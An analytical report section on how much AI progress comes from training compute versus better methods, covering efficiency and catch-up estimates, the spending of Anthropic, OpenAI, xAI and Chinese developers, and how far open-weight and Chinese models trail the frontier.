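A newer study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), allows for differences between developers. The three MIT researchers asked whether leading companies owe their position to compute or to private methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a public leaderboard. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with scores adjusted so that pure guessing earns zero.

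They fitted this equation:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(*C*) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a model's score, *y*. On the right, *C* is training compute, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. δ represents progress that all developers share, and depends on which of three periods the model came out in. ν represents the developer's own methods, the "secret sauce", and ε is whatever else makes a particular model better or worse than expected.

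The coefficient β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That raises a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a score of 95 percent only to 97.7 percent. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods could therefore trail by 19 points on a moderately hard test and by fewer than 3 on an easy one. The small gap on the easy test, where the leader still makes fewer than half as many mistakes, is not evidence that the follower has caught up in compute.

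In the equation, shared progress raises log-odds by 0.69 between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024. Dividing by β converts this into a compute factor of 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last to reach the same performance. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly rate is roughly 3.4x, close to the older estimate.

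Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in their data from each period. These were Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| OpenAI's methods compared with Meta's | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
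| Total (parts rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise in score from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. When the researchers broke down each model's score separately, compute explained 77 percent of Llama 2's and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. They summarise this as compute explaining 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier, and conclude that no company or country is likely to keep the lead without better access to compute. This is the strongest statistical support for Amodei's view that leaders stay ahead by buying more chips.

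The pattern is different for ordinary models. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Private methods matter, but the researchers found that they help more with improving small models than with advancing the frontier.

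They also measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed low score of 15 percent. It fell 50-fold among major developers, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The data cover 26 months after a model first reached this score, so the yearly declines were at least 6-fold and 63-fold.

But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure is enough for only about 100 billion tokens of training at Minitron's size, so it evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The 50-fold fall is a fair measure of the compute the last step took for a company that already owned a stronger model. A developer starting from nothing would have had to train that model too.

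### How much frontier compute really grew

The claim about the frontier relies on a 5,000-fold increase in compute, from about 8 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B to 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, and both figures are doubtful.

Llama 2 70B was the best first-period model in the data, but OpenAI had released a better model, GPT-4, in March 2023, four months before Llama 2. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models of that generation used around 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 12 times Llama 2's compute. Using that estimate as the starting point, with nothing else changed, reduces the growth to about 400-fold.

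The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from a website that estimates the size of closed models, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. The figure is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said only that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If the training compute of the largest models grew at its usual rate of fivefold a year, it rose only 23-fold in the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

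With 5,000-fold growth in compute and a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, compute accounts for 81 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. With 23-fold growth in compute, that share falls to 61 percent, about the same as in Ho and colleagues' data. Better methods would then play a much bigger role at the frontier than the headline result suggests.

The 7.5 is uncertain too. Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression on smaller sets of models, and the last column below converts their coefficients in the same way as before:

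| Models included | Number | Gain in log-odds from 10x compute | Implied shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2x |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7x |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51x |

The estimates of 2.2x and 1.7x are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. For the larger models, which are closest to the frontier, extra compute helps much less and better methods help much more. With compute growing 23-fold, an estimate of 51x would put compute's share at 44 percent, while 2.2x would put it at 80 percent. The data are therefore compatible with compute being the main driver of frontier progress, but don't establish it.

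In the full sample, all of the shared progress also falls between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a larger dataset. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tests, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found more shared progress on a mathematics test, 11x instead of 7.5x. A single yearly rate does not show these differences between subjects.

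Mertens and colleagues were aware of the problem with closed models and repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, listed at 10^25.8 (about 6 × 10²⁵) FLOP, and compute again appeared to be the main cause of improvement. But their formula gives the same figure if it counts all of V3's 671 billion parameters over its 14.8 trillion training tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times lower.

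On the lower figure, compute grew only about fourfold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3. With the study's main coefficient of 0.79, that growth explains about 0.5 of a 1.8 rise in log-odds. This is only a rough check, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would also change the coefficient. The lower figure would also help explain why DeepSeek, a company known for saving compute, looked so inefficient in the study.

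The study is also limited by its age, because it excluded reasoning models and nearly all the leading models since then have been reasoning models. The researchers left them out because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. They report that adding the ten excluded models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor.

### How fast followers catch up

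In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who researches AI governance, studied only catch-up progress. He compared Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten tests run by Artificial Analysis. For each score, in steps of five points, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

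The median rate across the scores was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he considered most informative was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. He expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a rate between 2x and 200x.

As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with about 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold saving, or 47-fold at a yearly rate. However, the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Before it was trained to reason, it was only about as good as its predecessor. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore needed again whenever someone used the model.

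Scher distinguished catch-up from progress at the frontier. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well older methods would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave them. He thought catch-up might be faster because followers can use shortcuts such as distillation. But better methods could matter more at the frontier if extra compute brings little improvement there.

### Objections to the catch-up rates

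Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that Scher's result depended on a few wasteful models. He wrote that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a later model matched Grok 3 with much less compute, the difference would then be due to Grok 3's inefficiency rather than to advances in methods. In Scher's data, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3, at a similar level and with much less estimated compute. Shah suggested giving separate rates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

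Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. Shah conceded that his claim about the models was wrong, but he thought the fall in the average was still significant.

His other objection was harder to answer, because the estimated rates ran from 1.15x to more than 19,000x a year depending on the score, even when Scher used only the most reliable compute figures. Including less certain figures, such as the one for Grok 4, produced a rate above 10¹⁶x a year. Epoch AI explains how such absurd numbers arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million.

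Image classifiers had already shown the same sensitivity. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halves every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88 percent every 0.67 months. These rates equal yearly efficiency gains of 3x and more than 200,000x. The highest scores tend to have the shortest histories, so a couple of models released close together can determine the trend.

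Shah also thought catch-up rates were too high because developers increasingly tune models to popular tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models move costs from training to use. The shift in costs can't explain all of the progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that small open models answering without extended reasoning had matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year earlier. Shah agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up.

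### Checking the forecasts

The two men also each forecast the least training compute with which any model would have reached a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

| | Best guess | 80 percent range | Fall implied by best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20x |
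| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13x |

Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 replaced three tests of general knowledge, competition mathematics and coding with harder ones, and the best model scored 51 at the time. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9 on the revised index. A fair test of the forecasts therefore needs a model that reached about 32.5 on the same version.

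Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B seems to qualify easily. It scored 43.5, according to Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026), and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B* gives its release date as 16 April 2026, more than five months before the deadline. Later scores for the same model, such as the 19 in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*, are much lower only because the index changed again.

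An estimate of Qwen3.6's training compute is missing. Qwen3.6 uses 3 billion parameters per token, whereas Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* gives 37 billion for the final version of the DeepSeek model. If Alibaba trained on as much text as DeepSeek did, Qwen3.6 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches Shah's best guess. If it took as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is almost the same size, it took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fivefold saving. Pretraining would have exceeded the top of Shah's range only if Alibaba had used more than about 56 trillion tokens. Some other model may have reached the target with less compute than Qwen3.6.

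Shah's range probably contained the right answer, and Scher's wider range almost certainly did. We can't tell from the outcome whose best guess was closer. The outcome also depends on the mix of tests. Qwen3.6 scored twice as high as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on agentic tests, 65.1 to 32.5, but only slightly higher on coding, 35.1 to 33.3. An index that gave coding more weight would have shown a much narrower lead.

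The forecasts concerned an old target. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* ranks the model tenth of 142 at its release and 100th of 242 now.

### How far the estimates disagree

Epoch AI surveyed the yearly estimates and found uncertainty ranges from about 1.1x to 300x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds new figures by placing scores from many tests on a single scale. For its main estimate, it measures how ability rises with compute in models built the same way, then attributes further improvement to better methods. Scher objected that the first step relied on just 12 of Meta's Llama models. The paper also estimates catch-up directly, much as Scher did, but has too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

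*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates to get 2.5x a year, focusing mainly on the compute needed to use a model rather than to train it.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, with updated data |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022 to 2025 | About 3.4x | 1.4x to 11x, for major developers |
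| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Catch-up, direct comparison | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x, for the next year |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the use of models | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Amodei's guess of 4x falls within every one of these ranges, so the studies neither confirm nor refute it.

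Epoch AI still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods and individual cases both point that way. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year. The best guess of 10x a year is higher because it includes later stages of training, where evidence is scarce. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, but that was a single advance, not a yearly rate. The guess also implies, awkwardly, that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier.

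*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites rates of algorithmic efficiency gain from 3x to 60x a year. The compute needed to reproduce a dangerous model falls to a tenth in about 25 months at 3x and in less than 7 months at 60x. At the faster rate, a law that applied only to training runs above a fixed size would soon miss such models.

### Why faster catch-up doesn't remove the lead

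The catch-up rates of 16x or 60x a year don't show that followers improve faster than leaders, whose rates are 3x or 4x, because the two kinds of rate have different starting points. Catch-up is measured from the compute a leader actually used, and the leaders' rate from the compute the best available methods required. Suppose a leader in a hurry uses 10 units of compute for a model that the best methods could have produced with 5. A year later methods have improved threefold, and a follower matches the model with 1.7 units. Catch-up progress is sixfold, although methods improved only threefold and the leader could have used them too. Distillation can raise the catch-up rate further without reducing the compute needed to build a model when there is no more advanced model to learn from.

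A higher catch-up rate shortens the lag. For the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, a rate of 16x a year would cut the lag from 11 months to 7, and 60x would cut it to 5. The lag never reaches zero while the leader has more compute, because the rate measures only how fast the compute needed to match existing models falls.

The frontier estimates rely mostly on open models, whose size and training data are public, and on guesses about closed ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic had private methods that improved much faster than everyone else's, the effect could look like extra compute or the peculiarities of a single model. The slower frontier rate is therefore only weak evidence that better methods matter little to the leaders. Neither rate measures what a frontier model costs, because that depends on how much of each saving the leading companies reinvest.

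## What companies did with the savings

Company accounts can help check Amodei's argument. As each level of ability gets cheaper, leading companies' spending on compute should hold steady or rise if they put the savings into stronger models, and fall if they keep the savings and stay at the same ability.

Spending has risen, as Epoch AI's long-run trends suggest. The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and its cost 3.5-fold. But these trends cover only final training runs and average over the years since 2020, so they could hide a recent change. The most detailed newer evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before a planned public share sale.

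### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is a 3.8-fold increase. If Epoch AI's two trends are right, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as it had a year earlier, so Anthropic's compute probably grew more than fivefold.

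The table shows how quickly this happened. Most of the revenue figures come from *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), and the ratios for early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 come from *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Michael Parekh, 2026). The last compute figure is Josh You's. The remaining figures are calculated by subtraction and division.

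| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.77 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $0.71 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $0.60 |

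Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute bill until the middle of 2026, and in the second quarter the company made its first operating profit, $974 million. It therefore kept some money it could have spent on chips. But the profit came from higher sales rather than lower spending on training, and in the following quarter the compute bill again grew faster than revenue.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research and development took most of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that serving customers took less than a third by the company's estimate, so the bill's growth is some evidence of reinvestment. Research and development's share of the $8.945 billion bill was more than $4.47 billion. Epoch AI put Anthropic's research compute for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, using press reports that predate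 the filing. Anthropic therefore seems to have spent more on research compute in six months than in the entire previous year.

OpenAI's accounts are less detailed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays a press report of OpenAI's audited results for 2025, which showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The 2024 and 2025 figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate. But with an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025, OpenAI was clearly not keeping its savings as profit.

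### The final run is a small part of the bill

Amodei's example treats a model's cost as the cost of a single training run. To work out how much of a company's research compute goes to final training runs, Denain and Wu needed its total spending on research compute and the part spent on those runs.

MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had to disclose the total when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. They estimated the cost of the Chinese companies' final runs from the training compute of their released models, converting operations to chip-hours and then to dollars as described earlier. A company pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different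 assumptions about chip speeds, rental prices and undisclosed training compute to see how much the result changed.

| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

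(The last column follows from the third.)

MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove spending on Hailuo experiments from the total. Z.ai's share may be too high because its total leaves out hardware the company owns. All three figures are shares of spending. Final runs make up a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

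Even with these uncertainties, a research programme can be expensive when its final run is cheap. If OpenAI had done its 2024 final runs with a third of the compute and nothing else had changed, its research bill would have fallen by only about 6 percent. A better method may make experiments cheaper too, but a company with more ideas than it can test will probably just run more experiments. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for V3 also covers only a final run.

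If followers could copy what leaders had found out, final runs should take a much larger share of followers' budgets than of leaders'. MiniMax fits this prediction to some extent, and distillation may have saved it some research. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. It does rule out the extreme view that followers only have to pay for final runs, since even MiniMax spent more than three dollars on other research compute for every dollar it spent on them.

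### GPT-5 and the smaller final run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the better model, but Epoch AI estimated that it took less compute to train. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, which would have more than doubled it in six months. In Epoch AI's comparison, Grok 4 used about five times as much compute as GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

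OpenAI apparently trained a stronger model with a smaller run instead of putting its savings into a run of the same size, which fits poorly with Amodei's argument as he stated it. By the narrowest definition of cost, the frontier got cheaper to reach for a while, even though models were improving unusually fast at the time.

OpenAI lost money in 2025, so it must have spent the savings rather than kept them as profit. It probably spent them on experiments, because experiments and other research work already took about nine-tenths of its research compute in 2024.

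Reinforcement learning was another use for the savings. At the start of 2025 it was at what Amodei called a crossover point, when modest spending on it bought large gains. A dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on pretraining, because chips run further below their peak speed when generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu allow for this in their estimates. If a company moves a dollar from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its training compute in FLOP therefore falls even though its spending hasn't changed.

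OpenAI also had to serve hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. A model with fewer active parameters needs less computation for every word it generates, and at that scale the saving may matter more than the cost of training. A company in this position can sensibly choose a smaller model and use more computation to train it. OpenAI's accounts don't separate the three uses well enough to show which mattered most.

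Later developments suggest that the 2025 drop in training compute was temporary. Epoch AI expected at the time that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute again, once the cheap gains from reinforcement learning ran out. OpenAI doesn't usually disclose its training compute, so it is hard to check this forecast against its later models. Anthropic's annualized research compute more than doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the filing's headline figures don't show how much went into final training runs.

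Moonshot, a follower, is a clearer example. Its researchers wrote in the Kimi K3 technical report that quick gains from letting models reason for longer had hidden a lack of growth in pretraining, and that this was an important reason their gap to the frontier had widened. Moonshot went back to scaling up pretraining, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "DeepSeek, Zhipu and Kimi compete for room to survive at the frontier".

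So the evidence supports a broader version of Amodei's premise than the one in his example. Leaders do reinvest, but in whatever currently improves their models most, which isn't always a bigger final run. More followers could have afforded the compute for GPT-5's final run than for Grok 4's, but very few could have matched the budget that paid for the research into how to use that compute so well.

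### What the followers spend

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by even more. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from Epoch AI's breakdown of spending by Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies' figures cover only part of the year, so the last row scales their compute spending up to twelve months.

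| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All compute, at a yearly rate | 6,800 | 240 | 384 |

Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai and about 28 times as much as MiniMax. The earlier examples assumed a tenfold gap in training compute, which gave a lag of 11 months. If training compute differed by the same ratios as total spending, and all three companies had the same methods, the lag would be 14 months for Z.ai and 16 months for MiniMax.

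The followers had the smallest budgets but spent the most on research compute relative to their revenue. Z.ai's research compute cost nearly seven times its revenue and MiniMax's nearly three times, while Anthropic's cost slightly less than its revenue.

In 2026 these companies raised far more. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek took in about 50 billion yuan, or $7 billion, in its first round of outside funding, and by August was seeking about as much again. According to a widely circulated note of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend the money within half a year. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion during the year. Z.ai raised about 4 billion yuan from its Hong Kong listing and planned to raise another 15 billion in Shanghai, for a total of about $2.7 billion. Huxiu's commentary relies partly on meeting notes and market rumours, so these sums are less certain than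 those in a securities filing.

If they are even roughly right, the company best known for training cheaply has decided it needs much more compute, as Amodei predicted in early 2025.

The money doesn't close the gap, however. Parekh reports that Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than four times as much as all the Chinese rounds above, including those only planned. The revenue gap is larger. Huxiu puts the combined yearly revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at slightly over $2 billion, based on their latest sales, and that of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $100 billion. The three Chinese companies also lack an older business to pay for their research, unlike Alibaba and Tencent, which together spent about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) on AI facilities and equipment in a single quarter. The spending gap between the leaders and the best-funded Chinese developers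 is therefore much smaller than the gap between Anthropic and MiniMax.

Li (2026) reports in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that analysts at the bank UBS estimate leading Chinese models cost roughly a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. The analysts credit smaller models, mixture of experts and other efficient techniques. Costs may also be low because the companies couldn't afford larger training runs. Their rush to raise money suggests that they saw their low spending at least partly as a constraint. Li names computing capacity as their main constraint, but this refers to serving models to customers rather than training them.

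### How xAI caught up

xAI took the opposite route. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had years of research behind them. It built a very large cluster of chips in Memphis, and by July 2025 it had Grok 4, one of the best models in the world, after a final run that cost about $490 million.

xAI doesn't seem to have been especially efficient. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably both inefficient for their size, and the comparison with GPT-5 suggests the same. If so, xAI made up for weaker methods with more chips. It also benefited from other companies' published discoveries, which it had the money to use. Thousands of other organisations could draw on the same discoveries, but hardly any of them reached the frontier.

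A fivefold compute advantage gave xAI only rough parity with OpenAI for that generation of models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still counted xAI, by then part of Musk's SpaceX, among the five leading developers whose chip use it tracks. But SpaceX also rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor, which signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). SpaceX may expect to earn more by renting out some of its chips than by training Grok on them.

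### Other reasons to spend

The accounts show that companies did not cut their budgets as training became more efficient, but they can't show that efficiency caused the rise in spending. If training methods had stopped improving, leading companies might have bought even more chips, because better models would have required more compute.

Investors' enthusiasm is a rival explanation, because a company with ample cash and willing lenders can buy more compute whether or not its last purchase paid off. At the end of June, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, because large investors seem willing to lend against Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, as long as suppliers such as Broadcom and Google take on part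 of the risk.

Some of the investors also have a second motive, because part of what they invest comes back to them as sales. Forlini describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all put money into Anthropic, sell it compute and buy its products. The spending is therefore less independent evidence of the value of stronger models than it would be if the money came only from customers.

Anthropic's explanation agrees with Amodei's, as expected since he runs the company. In the filing, Anthropic says that its models depend on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". The filing is meant to persuade people to buy shares, although a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's plan as a bet on AI that speeds up AI research, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if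 the bet fails. That would be a reason to put compute into research whatever happens to the cost of a single model.

Revenue is a better test than spending of whether greater ability keeps its value, and Anthropic's results so far suggest that it does. Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.7 billion to $16.8 billion in two quarters because people paid for its models. But growth slowed from about 150 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Williams can't tell whether the slowdown was temporary or a sign that demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was nearing its limit.

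The answer matters because Anthropic has already promised much of its future revenue. Forlini counts between $542 billion and $567 billion in commitments for future compute and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts run for as long as 20 years. Williams estimates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup the money. If its revenue falls short, it could struggle to pay, and its compute might stop growing, while Amodei's argument requires that growth to continue. The contracts also make future spending harder to interpret, because a large compute bill in 2028 may reflect what Anthropic believed about stronger models when it signed in 2026 more than what it has learned since.

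## How far behind cheaper developers are

To estimate how far ahead a bigger compute budget puts a developer, researchers compare the release dates of models with similar test scores. Most budgets are secret, so instead of sorting developers by budget, they usually compare Chinese models with American ones, or open-weight models with closed ones.

Both groups only roughly represent cheaper developers. Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, and most of their developers spend far less than OpenAI or Anthropic. But rich companies publish weights too. Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, nearly twice its figure for GPT-4. The best American open-weight model of early December 2026 came from Amazon.

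### Looking back and looking forward

The *backward-looking gap* is the time since the frontier was at the level of the follower's best current model. This is what "lag" has meant so far. The *forward-looking gap* is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same test scores on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts this as a gap of 4.3 months. The forward-looking gap in September 2024 was the same 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until R1 came out in January 2025.

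A short backward-looking gap can hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show how long a follower would need to gain the other nine points.

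Both gaps also jump because developers release models at irregular intervals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag would have been 52 days if measured on 23 October, when Moonshot introduced the model.

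A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, which adds uncertainty about how far behind it is. The July 2026 blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models on Epoch AI's index, 5.3 months behind the weaker one and 4.4 months behind the stronger. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on individual release dates, but they can hide a real change of pace.

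scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models and predicted that they would reach the estimated level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave selected users access to that model. The 90 percent range was roughly 9 to 14 months. A Chinese model may have reached that level sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index Raschka uses, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. If the two indexes agree, a Chinese developer took only about six and a half months to match Mythos Preview.

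### Epoch AI's and Mozilla's estimates

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024.

Those data stop in December 2025. In a newer version of the index, Epoch AI (2026) gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first American model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out five months earlier, so the lag was still within the old range.

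Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. These figures are lower than the seven months for China partly because Meta, an American company, used to publish some of the best open models. *How far behind are open models* finds almost the same lag for Chinese open models as for all open models since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but a notably larger lag for Chinese models before then.

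The four-month figure also depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its test results many times and recalculated every model's score. If an open model beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of these samples, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag from four months to six. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress, since the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Six months therefore seems a better estimate of how long open models took to match closed ones.

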